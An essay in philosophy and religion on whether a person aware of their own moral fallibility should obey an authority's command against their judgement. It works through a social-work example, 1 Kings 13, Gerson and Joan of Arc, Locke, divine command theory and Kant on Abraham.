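# Moral fallibility and the limits of trusting a purported authority's commands

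## The question: can a fallible person be justified in obeying against their own moral judgement?

Philosophers of ethics, politics and religion have long asked whether someone who knows that their moral judgement is fallible should obey a wiser authority whose command seems wrong to them. The question also arises in ordinary work, as when a trainee social worker thinks that an elderly client has a right to know that the police have arrested his daughter. Her supervisor, who has thirty years' experience and has several times been right where the trainee was wrong, tells her to say nothing. After careful thought, the trainee still believes that silence would wrong the client, but she remembers feeling this sure before and being mistaken.

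Her hesitation stems from moral fallibility, the fact that a person's sincere and careful moral judgements can be false. Nguyen (2011), in *An Ethics of Uncertainty*, attributes this fallibility to the fact that people make most moral judgements quickly, by applying difficult concepts to changing situations, and rely on unproven intuitions or principles. People judge that a stranger is hiding something or that rain is coming in much the same way, and Nguyen sees no reason to exempt moral judgements from the doubt that applies to these.

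The supervisor is a purported authority, meaning someone or something that claims to have a right to obedience, or that others claim has one. A purported authority may or may not actually have that right.

### Commands, advice and authority

"Do this" can be a command or a piece of advice. In the chapter *Of Counsell* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes distinguished the two by the speaker's reason. Someone who commands gives no reason beyond their own will, while someone who gives counsel, Hobbes's word for advice, argues from the good that the act will do the hearer. He concluded that a person can be obliged to do what another commands, for instance after promising to obey, but never what another advises, because the harm of ignoring advice falls on whoever ignores it. That last reason is weak for moral advice, because if the supervisor is right and the trainee speaks anyway, the client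 suffers for it.

Hobbes also held that people give commands for their own benefit. N. P. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, builds on Joseph Raz's theory that authority must be based on the reasons of the people under it, and argues that someone who gives orders for personal gain, with no thought for those who receive them, has no authority over them. But both agree that to command someone is to ask them to act because the commander said so. A colleague's request to attend a meeting gives an employee one more reason to weigh against other work, while the boss's order settles the matter, at least as far as the job is concerned. A parent can send a child to bed with "Because I told you to", but a stranger who says the same puts the child under no duty. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent, because their force comes from who gave the order and would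 be the same for a different order from the same person.

Practical authority is the power to give others a duty to act by telling them to. Theoretical authority is the standing of an expert, whose word is a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of a doctor's diagnosis. A person can have either kind of authority without the other. A retired judge may understand justice better than her neighbours and still have no power to give them orders. A traffic officer has the power to direct drivers at a junction without knowing more about ethics than they do. As N. P. Adams points out, it is often rational to defer to people who have no standing to demand it.

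Deference means believing or doing something because someone else says so, without being convinced by their reasons. If the supervisor explains that the daughter wants to tell her father herself tomorrow, and the trainee sees the point, the supervisor has persuaded her and she has no need to defer. She is also not deferring if she keeps quiet only because she fears losing her place.

### The fallibility argument

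The trainee's reason for giving way, despite what she believes, can be set out in four steps:

1. My moral judgements are sometimes false, even when I am sincere and careful.
2. The authority's moral judgements are false less often than mine.
3. So when we disagree, the error is more probably mine.
4. So when we disagree, I should obey.

Simple arithmetic supports the move from the first two steps to the third. Suppose the trainee answers yes-or-no questions of this kind correctly 80 times in 100, the supervisor does so 95 times in 100, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, they will disagree about 23 times. The supervisor will be right in about 19 of these disagreements, or 83 per cent, and the trainee in about 4.

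These figures are averages over all their disagreements, but the trainee faces a particular one. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that the weight an adviser deserves depends on the circumstances of the disagreement, including how absurd the adviser's answer seems. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates $28 and the other $280, the first may reasonably trust her own sum. Elga would likewise believe a weather forecaster who predicted snow, but would conclude that one who predicted a rain of eggplants had gone mad. A good record therefore does not establish step 3 for every order, least of all for one that strikes the hearer as monstrous. However, if each friend finds the other's answer insane, and each has had to concede about half of their past clashes of this sort, neither has grounds for favouring her own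 answer.

Few moral disagreements can be settled the way a calculator settles a dispute over a restaurant bill, and this makes step 2 harder to defend. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, contrasts moral advisers with scientists and engineers, whose claims others can check against independent evidence. Dowding argues that people grant authority on moral questions only so far as it fits their own moral judgements. If so, the supervisor's good record is less independent than it looks, because the trainee compiled it using their own later judgement.

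The argument also needs a premise linking what is probably true to what one should do. David Enoch (2014) supplies one in *Moral Deference*. He argues that, other things being equal, people have a moral duty to minimise the risk that they will act wrongly, so they are sometimes required to defer to a moral expert. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, accepts that refusing to defer can be reckless when one reasonably thinks another person is better placed to judge, but maintains that a presumption against moral deference remains, based on the ideal of adults who make up their own minds. Alison Hills, whom Knutzen treats as the best-known opponent of moral deference, goes further and holds that normal adults have strong reasons not to defer to moral experts, with some exceptions.

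The condition "other things being equal" is important here. A 17 per cent chance that the trainee is right counts for little if silence only delays the news by a day, but for a great deal if silence means that the client will never see his daughter again.

Nguyen instead concludes from our fallibility that disagreement with a trustworthy person should lower our confidence, prompt us to recheck our thinking and make us slower to act, whereas complete moral obedience means giving up moral thinking altogether. In the trainee's case, being slower to act happens to favour the supervisor, who has asked her only to keep quiet, but if she were ordered to do something drastic, it would favour refusing.

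One reply, which does not dispute the error rates, is that people also rely on their own fallible judgement to choose an authority and recognise its voice. Sartre (1946) gives a classic version in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, where a person who hears a voice must still decide whether it is an angel's, and a person who picks a priest to consult already knows, more or less, what that priest will advise. Elga makes the same point about experts, writing that "not even a perfect advisor deserves absolute trust", since nobody should be certain of their own ability to pick good advisers. The reply does not establish that judgements about whom to trust are as unreliable as moral judgements, just as many people who could not set a broken bone can still tell a surgeon from a quack.

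### What the hearer needs to have right

The trainee could go wrong in several places besides her view about honesty. She is justified in obeying only if she has good reason to believe all of the following:

1. Someone issued a command.
2. The command came from the supposed source.
3. The source is good and well informed.
4. She has understood the command correctly.
5. The matter falls within what the source may decide.

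Perhaps the supervisor was only thinking aloud or giving advice. Perhaps the instruction reached the trainee through a colleague who garbled it or made it up.

The third condition has several parts that can fail separately. Hobbes required first that a good counsellor's interests not conflict with those of the person asking, and then that the counsellor have experience and long study of the business in hand. Someone can also have either knowledge or good judgement without the other. Elga imagines a forecaster who has all the data but is drunk, and another who reasons perfectly but does not know that Elga has been secretly seeding the clouds. Elga should still defer to the second forecaster in a way, by believing what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Similarly, a trainee would do what the supervisor would order if she knew, say, that the client has already heard a rumour. Working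 that out again takes judgement, though in an office the trainee can ask the supervisor.

Sartre gives an example that bears on the fourth condition. A Jesuit had failed repeatedly as a young man and took his failures as a sign that God meant him for the religious life. Sartre remarks that he could equally have taken them as a sign to become a carpenter or a revolutionary. A command in plain words is less open to interpretation, but "Say nothing" could still mean that she should say nothing today, that she should never say anything, or that she should lie if he asks.

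The fifth condition concerns the limits of the authority's remit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a manager's order may override an employee's view about the most efficient way to work, but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, a supervisor who can decide who breaks bad news, and when, may have no say over whether a trainee permanently deceives a client.

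Small doubts about each condition add up. Suppose that the trainee's credence, her degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.9 for each of the five conditions, and that the conditions are independent. Her credence that all five hold is then 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 0.59, which is not far from even odds. Independence is a simplification. Without it, her credence that all five hold could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, depending on how her doubts overlap.

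The hearer can still become more confident as she investigates. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga once used dwindling probabilities of this kind against a historical argument for Christianity. A Biola University page on the dispute explains the reply, which was that new evidence can make a whole chain of claims more probable than its first link used to be. A telephone call to the supervisor, for example, might raise several of the trainee's credences at once. But the whole set cannot, even with new evidence, be more probable than its least probable member is at the time.

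### Why so much of the debate concerns God

Divine command theory is the view that moral obligations consist in, or depend on, the commands of God. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theological Voluntarism* (2002) separates two versions. On the normative version, there is one supreme obligation, to obey God, and acts such as theft are wrong because God has forbidden them. The metaethical version is a theory of what obligation is and does not imply that anyone has obligations. Neither version requires belief in God, just as it would still be true that privates ought to obey lieutenants if an army happened to have no lieutenants.

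According to the fallibility argument, a person should obey because the commander knows better than they do what is right, as an expert does, whereas in divine command theory the command itself makes the act obligatory. A person can accept either view and reject the other.

God is a good first test of how far the fallibility argument reaches. A perfectly good and all-knowing commander is right 100 times in 100, where the supervisor was right 95 times, so in any real disagreement the hearer is certainly mistaken. The third condition holds by definition, and most believers would grant the fifth. If there are still commands that a person should not act on, the reason must be doubt about whether God commanded anything or what the command meant. Kant rested the case against Abraham's obedience on these points. Any limits that remain in God's case should also hold for lesser authorities, since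 a human commander may also be ignorant or have bad motives. The lesser authority does have one advantage, since a supervisor is much easier to identify than the source of a voice from heaven.

### Justified, blameless and right

An act is right if morality requires or allows it, given the facts. A person is justified in acting if the reasons available to them at the time are good enough. They are blameless if they do not deserve blame, whether or not the act is right or justified.

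Suppose the supervisor wanted silence only to spare the office a complaint, and hid this well. The trainee had good evidence for all five conditions and obeyed. She was justified, and nobody should blame her, but she wronged the client. If she had obeyed out of laziness, without asking who wrote the note on her desk, her silence might have been right by luck, but she would not have been justified. If she had misread the note at the end of a double shift, her reasons would have been poor, but most people would forgive her. Paths of Love (2022) explains that, in Catholic teaching on the mistaken conscience, blame depends on whether the person's ignorance is their own fault.

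The fallibility argument is about whether a person is justified in obeying. An act of obedience with terrible results does not refute it, because a person can have excellent reasons to trust an authority that is wrong in a particular case. But being justified in obeying does not show that the person did the right thing.

Depending on the case, the doubt is about who is speaking, whether the speaker is good, what the command means, or whether the hearer's own moral view is right.

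## The prophet deceived at Bethel: tests for whether a command comes from God

In *1 Kings, Chapter 13*, from the Bible translation published by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), a man dies because he wrongly believes a command comes from God. The man, an unnamed "man of God," travels from Judah to Bethel to denounce King Jeroboam's altar. He announces that the altar will break apart as a sign, and it does. When the king stretches out a hand and orders his arrest, the hand withers, and the man of God restores it by praying. The king then invites him home to eat, but he refuses because God has told him not to eat or drink there and not to return by the road he came on.

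An old prophet from the town rides after him and repeats the invitation, and the man of God refuses again. The old prophet answers that he is a prophet too, and that an angel has told him to bring the visitor back for a meal. This is a lie, but the man of God believes it and goes. During the meal, the old prophet receives a genuine message from God and tells his guest that, because he has broken God's command, he will not be buried with his ancestors. A lion kills the man of God on his way home.

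Eating bread is not wicked, so the man of God did not have to choose between obedience and conscience. He wanted to obey God but misjudged which message was God's.

### What the man of God could have checked

The man of God had some warning that the old prophet might be lying. The old prophet mentioned an angel only after the man of God had refused his first invitation. He also gave no sign to support his claim, although the man of God had given one himself that day. The man of God could also have prayed for guidance, since God had answered his prayer to restore the king's hand a few hours earlier.

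The direct command was also better supported than the report. The report could cancel the command only if the old man was honest, he had really seen or heard something, and it was an angel sent by God. If the man of God had a credence of 0.9 in each of these, and they were independent, his credence in all three would be about 0.73. That leaves roughly one chance in four that the command still stood. By eating, he would risk disobeying God to avoid missing a meal.

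A later message may still revoke an earlier one. In Genesis an angel stops Abraham from sacrificing Isaac, and few readers think Abraham should have carried on. But that angel spoke directly to Abraham, and wrongly sparing Isaac would have been far less terrible than wrongly killing him.

The *Babylonian Talmud* counts the man of God among the prophets who disobey their own prophecies. It also discusses a second man killed by a lion, who had refused a prophet's order to hit him. To explain how this man could have known that the prophet was genuine, it says that a prophet must either give a sign or have an established record. The old man of Bethel had given no sign, and he and his guest were strangers.

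Bible Claret's *1 Kings* suggests that the old prophet was running his own test. If his visitor disobeyed and went unpunished, the visitor's mission would be doubtful. By that standard, the lion that killed the visitor proved the mission genuine, and the old prophet asked his sons to bury him beside the man he had deceived.

### Fulfilled predictions

Most believers learn of God's commands through someone else's report. *Prophets and Prophecy*, an encyclopedia article, traces this to the scene in Deuteronomy where the Israelites are afraid to hear God directly and ask Moses to listen for them. Moses later promises them more prophets after his death. The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *Testing Prophecy* points out the obvious difficulty of telling true prophets from false ones.

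According to Deuteronomy 18, if a prophet predicts something in God's name and it does not happen, the message did not come from God. This test catches frauds and people who wrongly believe they are inspired if they commit themselves to a date, but often too late to help. Hobbes, in *Of a Christian Common-Wealth*, the third part of *Leviathan*, objected that a prophet can predict something for after the hearer's lifetime, or for no particular time. The man of God's hearers could not check his main prophecy, because it concerned a king who would desecrate the altar some three centuries later. But he also predicted that the altar would break, which they could check the same day.

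Predictions of disaster are harder to test, because God may relent. Jonah announced the fall of Nineveh, the people repented, and the city survived. Hananiah, a rival of the prophet Jeremiah, promised that Babylon's power would be broken within two years. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Yirmeyahu and Chananya Son of Azur (chapter 28)*, Jeremiah said he hoped so too, then proposed a test based on Deuteronomy 18. Some commentators whom AlHaTorah discusses take him to mean that only promises of good things can be tested by whether they come true.

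The test also applies only to predictions, not commands. The command "Do not eat bread" predicts nothing, so a hearer can trust it only because the speaker has been right about something else.

### Content that overrides a sign

Deuteronomy 13 describes a prophet whose sign comes true but who urges people to worship other gods. It tells them not to listen, because God is testing their loyalty. This is a test of the command's content, and it overrides a successful test of its source.

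The ancient rabbis disagreed about how such a prophet could produce a real sign. Yeshivat Har Etzion quotes Rabbi Yose the Galilean, who thought that God might test people even with signs in the sun and stars. Rabbi Akiva thought that God would never grant such signs to an idolater, so the passage must concern a true prophet who later became a false one. If Akiva is right, a prophet's good record does not guarantee that his next message comes from God.

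Hobbes required a true prophet both to perform miracles and to agree with the established religion. He cited the deceived man of God to show how hard prophets are to judge, since even a true prophet had believed a false one. He also thought that miracles had ceased, so nobody in his own day could meet both requirements.

A content test can protect people from a clever wonder-worker, but it relies on what they already believe. If their religion is mistaken, they will reject the prophet who comes to correct it. Rulers could easily exploit Hobbes's version, because he read "revolt from the Lord your God" as equivalent to revolt from the king. A moral content test has a similar weakness if, as skeptical theists hold, humans cannot judge God's reasons. No test for idolatry or wickedness would have exposed the false message at Bethel, which was an invitation to a meal.

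### The messenger's character and the community's judgement

Looking into a messenger's life can reveal greed, vanity or a habit of lying, but it can't settle whether a particular message comes from God. The old prophet falsely claimed that an angel had spoken to him, then delivered a true message from God during the same visit. *Matthew Henry's Commentary* offers no explanation for God's choice of messenger except that God willed it, and compares it to God's speaking to Balaam through his donkey. A truthful person can also sincerely report a delusion.

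A community can compare many reports, but agreement among them doesn't prove that a command comes from God. When King Ahab asked 400 prophets about a planned war, all of them told him to fight, but the only true prophet was Micaiah, whom he consulted afterwards. In the *Babylonian Talmud*, Rabbi Isaac holds that no two prophets deliver the same message in the same words, so the identical language of the 400 showed that they were false prophets. His rule detects copying, but not a shared mistake that people express in different words.

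In the Talmud's best-known story about communal judgement, the oven of Akhnai in the tractate Bava Metzia, Rabbi Eliezer and his colleagues disagree about whether an oven built in sections, with sand between them, can become ritually impure. Eliezer calls for proofs that he is right. A carob tree moves, a stream flows backwards and the walls of the study house lean, but his colleagues reply that none of this settles a point of law. Finally, a voice that really does come from heaven declares that Eliezer is right. Rabbi Joshua answers by quoting Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explains that God gave the law at Sinai, and that the law requires judges to follow the majority. God is said to have laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

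The rabbis do not dispute who is speaking, but they deny that a voice may decide this kind of question, which is the fifth condition the trainee social worker had to consider. They rely on an earlier command from the same God. The medieval philosopher Maimonides took a similar view, and Daat Emet's *A Clarification on the Issue of Prophets in Israel* quotes his remark that prophecy does not help in interpreting the law. Such a rule prevents anyone from winning a legal argument by claiming a revelation. However, it also allows a mistaken majority to prevail, as apparently happened with the oven, and Eliezer suffered as well, because his colleagues went on to ban him.

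### Gerson's tests and the trial of Joan of Arc

Jean Gerson, chancellor of the University of Paris, wrote three treatises on telling true visions from false, in 1401, 1415 and 1423. The first, a guide for his brother, a monk, compares a revelation to a gold coin, which a money-changer tests by weight, flexibility, durability, stamp and colour. The corresponding qualities are humility, discretion, patience, truth and charity. Much of the test therefore concerns the vision's effects on the person who has it.

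According to Edwards, in *How to Deal with the Restless Dead?*, Gerson's second treatise adds six questions for the examining priest: who had the revelation, what it means, why it is supposed to have happened, whom the visionary asked for advice, how the visionary lives and where the revelation came from. Gerson also described a woman of Arras who starved herself because she believed God had commanded it. He thought a demon was responsible, though he knew illness could also cause delusions.

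Good effects are weaker evidence than bad ones. Gerson and his contemporaries believed that a devil could imitate piety and sound doctrine, and even without devils a delusion can make someone kinder or calmer. Edwards reports that Gerson admitted there was no general and infallible rule, or hardly any that humans could apply, and that the examiner needed a gift from the Holy Spirit. In practice he trusted educated clergymen and distrusted any teaching by women. His tests therefore depended on a judge whose own gift someone else would have to recognise. A judge who shared Gerson's prejudice could also reject a true message because of who brought it.

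Churchmen applied such tests to Joan of Arc, a peasant girl who said the voices of saints had told her to help the French king against the English. Clergymen questioned her at Poitiers in 1429, found nothing wrong with her faith or conduct, and advised the king to let her go to the besieged city of Orléans, where success would be the sign that God had sent her. The English abandoned the siege on 8 May. Hobbins (2024) dates Gerson's authentic tract about her to 14 May. Gerson was suspicious of women visionaries, but he defended belief in Joan, citing her conduct and the justice of her cause. He also warned that the French could still lose God's help through ingratitude, so even a later defeat would not have refuted her.

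Gerson died that July. Joan's enemies captured her in 1430, and a church court allied with the English tried her at Rouen the following year. The judges asked how she would know if the devil appeared to her as an angel. She said she had doubted Saint Michael at first but came to believe in him because of the good things he taught her. The judges gave more weight to her refusal to let the Church on earth decide about her voices. Theologians at the University of Paris concluded that she had either invented her revelations or received them from evil spirits, and the English burned her in May 1431. Another church court annulled the verdict in 1456.

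The examiners at Poitiers and Rouen both looked at Joan of Arc's life, her beliefs and her willingness to accept correction. She passed at Poitiers, where the examiners served the French king, but not at Rouen, where they served his enemies. The tests left so much to judgement that politics could decide the result.

### Locke on strength of conviction

John Locke tried to find a more reliable test for revelation in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. *Locke on Enthusiasm*, by Boespflug and Pasnau, explains that he added a chapter on enthusiasm in 1700, when Quakers and other dissenters were worshipping and publishing more freely. He used "enthusiasm" to mean confidence in a supposed revelation without adequate reason to think it was one.

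Suppose a woman feels certain that God has revealed something to her. Locke distinguishes perceiving that it is true from perceiving that God revealed it. If she can see for herself that it is true, as with a theorem in Euclid, she does not need a revelation. If she believes it because God revealed it, she needs grounds for thinking that he did. An enthusiast can offer only the strength of her conviction, so her reasoning is circular. She takes it to be a revelation because she firmly believes it, and she believes it because she takes it to be a revelation.

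Strong conviction can't show that a command comes from God, because people with contradictory inspirations are equally sure of them, and God cannot have inspired both sides. Saint Paul was confident that he was doing right when he persecuted Christians. Locke concluded that people need evidence besides their own conviction, such as the burning bush that Moses saw or the sign that Gideon requested. "Reason must be our last judge and guide in everything," he wrote. He meant that reason has to judge whether God revealed something, not that it has to prove what God revealed.

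In the preceding chapter, Locke argues that when a person's judgement is only probable, it should give way to a conflicting revelation, because God cannot err. This is the fallibility argument with conditions, since reason must still decide whether the message is a revelation and what its words mean. If the person's own knowledge is certain, no supposed revelation can overturn it. Reports of revelations call for even more scrutiny than direct revelations, just as someone who reads about the flood cannot be as sure of it as Noah was.

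If God revealed a claim and the hearer has understood it correctly, the claim is true. So she cannot consistently be more confident that both these things happened than that the claim is true. If, after considering all the evidence, she is 99 per cent sure that the claim is false, she can be at most 1 per cent sure that God revealed it and that she understood it correctly. Locke's example of certainty is that one body cannot be in two places at once. A moral judgement may not be able to reach that certainty, though Kant thought it could in the case of the voice Abraham hears.

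The Quaker theologian Robert Barclay had already answered this kind of argument by holding that the inner light is self-evident and needs no more outside proof than the principle that a contradiction cannot be true. Boespflug and Pasnau take this seriously because Locke also has to accept some things without further proof. Locke says that our most basic knowledge is irresistible, like bright sunshine, which is very close to what Barclay says about the inner light. Locke can reply that self-evidence depends on seeing how ideas fit together, not merely on feeling compelled. His position is also stronger in practice, since people's inner lights often conflict, while hardly anyone's leads them to accept contradictions.

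Locke allowed one exception, for inspirations to do what reason or scripture already approves. He thought people run no risk in following these, even if they did not come from God. A person moved to feed a hungry neighbour need not investigate where the impulse came from. The source becomes crucial when the act would otherwise seem wrong or pointless, which is also when people appeal to the fallibility argument.

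### An order that nobody can recognise

Sometimes the hearer cannot tell who sent a message, even when it came from the right person. Jordan (2013), in *Divine Commands or Divine Attitudes?*, imagines a sergeant who wants Johnson, a soldier under his authority, to clean the latrines. The sergeant writes "Clean the latrines!", seals the note in an envelope and leaves it in a hollow tree, where Johnson finds it on a hike. For all Johnson knows, the note is a joke, a code or an order for someone else. Jordan concludes that the sergeant has not commanded Johnson to do anything.

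The example is aimed at Robert Adams, a leading defender of divine command theory. Adams requires that God deliberately cause a sign, that God intend to command something by it, and that the audience be able to understand it as conveying that command. The sergeant's note meets the equivalent conditions, so Jordan adds that the audience must also be able to recognise where the command comes from, though they need not actually do so. If the sergeant had told Johnson to expect a note in the tree, and Johnson had talked himself out of believing it was genuine, the note would still have been a command.

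Under this requirement, if an honest doubter cannot reasonably be expected to recognise a message as God's, then God has not commanded them, and they do not disobey God by refusing. A human commander may not realise that the recipient cannot tell who sent an order, but an all-knowing God would.

It also creates a difficulty for divine command theory, which Danaher, in *In Defence of the Epistemological Objection to Divine Command Theory*, sets out in three steps:

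1. According to divine command theory, God's commands bind only people who know of them or successfully receive them.
2. Some people reasonably do not believe in God, and so cannot meet this condition.
3. Therefore, if the theory is true, these people have no moral obligations.

But an atheist is obviously obliged not to torture children. Danaher supports the first step partly with the principle that "ought implies can", since people cannot follow a rule if they cannot know what it requires. A believer could reject the second step by arguing that every atheist is unreasonable. Jordan thinks this would be very hard to show, and the believer would also have to show that atheists are morally to blame for their mistake.

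A more common reply is that people need to recognise that a demand has authority over them, but need not know who made it. *Divine command theory and psychopathy* (Wielenberg, 2020) quotes Matthew Flannagan's example of a man who sees a "private property" sign at a beachfront house and understands that he must keep out, although he does not know who put it up. Similarly, God could bind atheists by making them aware that cruelty is forbidden.

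Wielenberg responds with the example of a city that runs short of money and puts up stop signs made of construction paper and crayon. Drivers can read the signs but have no reason to think they are official, so the signs do not oblige anyone to stop. Jordan adds that even if the sergeant conditioned Johnson to feel bound by any sentence ending in an exclamation mark, the note in the tree would still not be an order.

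These examples show that feeling bound is not enough, but John also knows that houses have owners and that owners may keep people out. Most atheists likewise have reasons for thinking cruelty wrong, such as the suffering of the victim, so the reply works fairly well for general moral duties but not for the ban on eating in Bethel. Nothing about bread and water suggests that they are forbidden, and the man of God had no reason to refuse them except God's command.

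## Abraham and the voice: Kant's comparison of certainties

The command in Genesis 22 is far graver than the false message at Bethel, which invited a man to a meal. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac, whom he loves, to the region of Moriah and sacrifice him as a burnt offering. Abraham sets out early the next morning with Isaac and two servants. On the third day he leaves the servants behind, telling them that he and the boy will worship and then come back. Isaac carries the wood and asks where the lamb is, and Abraham answers that God will provide it. He builds an altar, ties Isaac up, lays him on the wood and takes the knife. Then an angel calls from heaven and tells him not to harm the boy, and Abraham instead sacrifices a ram caught in a thicket.

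In Genesis, the narrator tells the reader from the start that God is speaking and that this is a test. Abraham doesn't know it is a test and has only what he hears to go on. In the Quran, he has only a dream in which he sacrifices his son. He asks his son's opinion, and the son tells him to do as God commands. Palmquist and Rudisill (2009), in *Three Perspectives on Abraham’s Defense against Kant’s Charge of Immoral Conduct*, compare the two versions and point out that Judaism, Christianity and Islam all praise Abraham for an act that most people would normally condemn.

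### Kant's answer to the voice

Immanuel Kant thought Abraham should have refused God's supposed command. In a footnote to *The Conflict of the Faculties* (1798), he wrote that Abraham should have replied, "That I ought not to kill my good son is quite certain." Abraham should have added that he was not certain the apparition was God, and never could be, even if its voice rang down from the visible heaven.

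Kant bases the second half of the reply on the claim that human senses cannot recognise an infinite being. Palmquist and Rudisill illustrate this with a straight railway track. If the track is a thousand miles long, the rails seem to meet at a vanishing point, and an endless track would look the same. Similarly, an experience of overwhelming power might come from God, a lesser spirit or a hallucination, and the experience alone does not show which. The boy Samuel makes the opposite mistake in the Bible when he hears God calling him at night and thinks the voice is human until a priest corrects him.

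This point about the senses means that nobody can ever know that a voice is God's, even if it tells the hearer to feed the poor. But Kant adds that if a voice commands something contrary to the moral law, the hearer can be sure that it is not God's, however majestic the apparition. Palmquist and Rudisill take Kant to allow a person to obey an inner voice, in the faith that it expresses God's will, as long as what it commands is not immoral.

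Abraham's reply requires only that he be surer of his duty to Isaac than of who is speaking to him. The content test also requires the premise that God never commands what morality forbids. Some believers deny that premise, but a person who was unsure about it could still accept Abraham's comparison.

### The inquisitor and the rule against acting in doubt

Kant had made the same comparison five years earlier, in *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, using the case of an inquisitor. The inquisitor must judge a heretic who is otherwise a good citizen, and he firmly believes that God permits or even requires him to put such people to death. Kant concludes that a man who passes this sentence shows that he has no conscience, rather than a mistaken one, because he could never be quite certain that he was not doing wrong.

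The inquisitor knows of the supposed command only through historical documents that other people wrote and interpreted. Kant says, mentioning Abraham, that a mistake would be possible even if the command seemed to come from God himself. Jonathan Bennett's English version presents Abraham as someone who was mistaken, while another translation uses the command to Abraham only as an example of one that appeared to come from God. On either reading, the inquisitor risks a man's life on a belief that could be false.

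Kant says it is certain that killing someone for his religious faith is wrong, unless God has ordered it in some extraordinary way, a possibility he calls the most remote. This concession is hard to square with *The Conflict of the Faculties*, where the immorality of a command proves that it is not God's. In the inquisitor's case, God might conceivably have given the order, but nobody could be sure enough of it to kill. Bernard (2015), in *What Did Abraham Actually Know?*, accordingly takes Kant's objection to Abraham to be more about what people can know than about what would be permissible if God had really spoken. Mahboobi-Arani, in *Kant’s Critical Analysis of the Story of Abraham*, likewise traces the objection to Abraham's lack of moral certainty that the command was divine.

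Kant's verdict on the inquisitor rests on a rule he borrowed from the Roman writer Pliny the Younger, that people should not do what they doubt. They must be certain that the act they are about to perform is not wrong, though they need not know the moral status of every possible act. Di Giulio (2024), in *Between Faith and Judgement*, explains that Kant was attacking probabilism, a doctrine in Catholic moral theology that allowed people to act on the mere opinion that an act may well be right. An opinion could qualify because many people held it or because especially competent authorities endorsed it. Di Giulio also reports that Gerson, who devised the tests for visions, was the first to use the term "moral certainty", by which he meant the certainty that comes from properly adopting a probable opinion. Kant required a stronger certainty than this, and thought that people who go looking for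 a respectable opinion to act on are usually deceiving themselves.

The rule therefore also applies when the authority is a human expert. Under it, the trainee social worker could not keep a secret from her client merely because her experienced supervisor thinks silence is permissible. She would have to be certain herself that it is permissible.

But the trainee also doubts whether she may speak, since the supervisor has often been right before. She must either tell the client or stay silent, and the rule seems to forbid both. Abraham would face the same deadlock if he had any doubt about whether he may refuse God. Kant avoids this only by holding that Abraham is certain he must not kill Isaac, and so is equally certain that he may refuse. The rule cannot provide this certainty, so Kant needs another source for it.

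### The Holy One of the Gospel

In an earlier work, the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant answers the idea of learning right and wrong from a superior being. He argues that nobody can derive morality from examples, because people must first test a potential model against moral principles to see whether that person deserves to be one. He applies this even to Jesus, "the Holy One of the Gospel", whom people must compare with their own ideal of moral perfection before they can recognise him as holy. He cites Jesus's question about why people call him good when only God is good. Kant then says that people get their concept of God as the highest good from the idea of moral perfection, which reason forms for itself.

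Kant's claim goes further than Sartre's remark about choosing a priest because it applies to a perfect adviser as well as a convenient one. Miracles are evidence of power and fulfilled predictions are evidence of knowledge, but an evil spirit could have both. The hearer needs some idea of goodness to conclude that the speaker is good. The second step of the fallibility argument, that the authority errs less often than I do about morality, therefore already relies on my moral judgement.

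It does not follow that people must trust their own judgement in every disagreement. Suppose a man sees that his teacher is honest, patient and generous to people who cannot repay her. She tells him to forgive a debt he thinks he is entitled to collect. He can accept the correction because he chose her as a teacher using other parts of his moral judgement, which did not depend on his opinion about debts.

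Abraham is less able to do this. If he is wrong to think that a father must not kill an innocent son, it is hard to say which of his moral beliefs he could still use to show that the speaker is good. He might point to the speaker's past kindness, but that relies on his belief that kindness to people like Isaac is a mark of goodness. Giving up a central moral belief removes much of the evidence that could justify deferring to someone else.

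A believer might object that Kant has the order wrong, since many people learn what goodness is from stories about God. Kant could accept this as a description of their upbringing. A child may learn arithmetic from a teacher and later use it to catch the teacher's mistakes. Someone who learned about mercy from scripture can likewise ask whether a particular command is merciful. If she could not, calling God good would mean only that God is God. Some defenders of divine command theory accept a version of that consequence, but then the fallibility argument doesn't help them, because it compares the authority's moral accuracy with the hearer's.

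### Certainty in someone who makes mistakes

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), a year before he published the footnote on Abraham, Kant admitted that he could be mistaken about whether something was a duty. It may seem inconsistent of him to let Abraham be "quite certain". Whether it is depends on which of these judgements he means:

1. A moral principle, such as that every person has a worth that others must respect.
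2. The application of a principle to a case, such as that this man must not do this to his son.
3. The verdict of conscience on whether the person has honestly examined the case.

Kant allows no mere opinions about moral principles. Di Giulio cites the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where Kant compares them with pure mathematics and says that a person must either know or refrain from judging. Kant does allow for error in applying the principles, and Di Giulio notes that their application is often uncertain. Conscience is a separate matter, because Kant calls an erring conscience "an absurdity".

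This infallibility covers very little. In a 1791 essay on attempts to justify God's permission of evil, Kant explains that he can be wrong when he judges that he is right, but not about whether he really believes he is right. A conscientious person can therefore do the wrong thing. Kant adds that, as far as guilt is concerned, nobody can require more of people who know they have acted according to conscience. In the terms used for the trainee, they may be blameless without having acted rightly.

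Abraham's certainty, then, cannot come from conscience. "I ought not to kill my good son" applies a principle to a case, and Kant concedes that people make mistakes in such applications. He can still say that some applications are more prone to error than others. Someone who regularly gets long division wrong can be certain that two and two make four. Moral applications tend to go wrong when the facts are unclear or duties conflict, as they do for the trainee. The facts are clear to Abraham, who knows that Isaac is innocent and that the knife would kill him.

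Abraham's case differs from an ordinary killing in that God may have commanded it. Kant would say that this makes no difference, because the moral law holds for every rational being and God's will always agrees with it. Thoughtful people have rejected this philosophical theory about God and morality. Abraham could be very confident in it, but Kant does not show that it is as certain as simple arithmetic. Kant's comparison still holds if Abraham has a small doubt about the theory, since he may be much less sure that the speaker is God. But even a small doubt is a problem for Kant's rule against acting in doubt, for the same reason that the rule left the trainee stuck.

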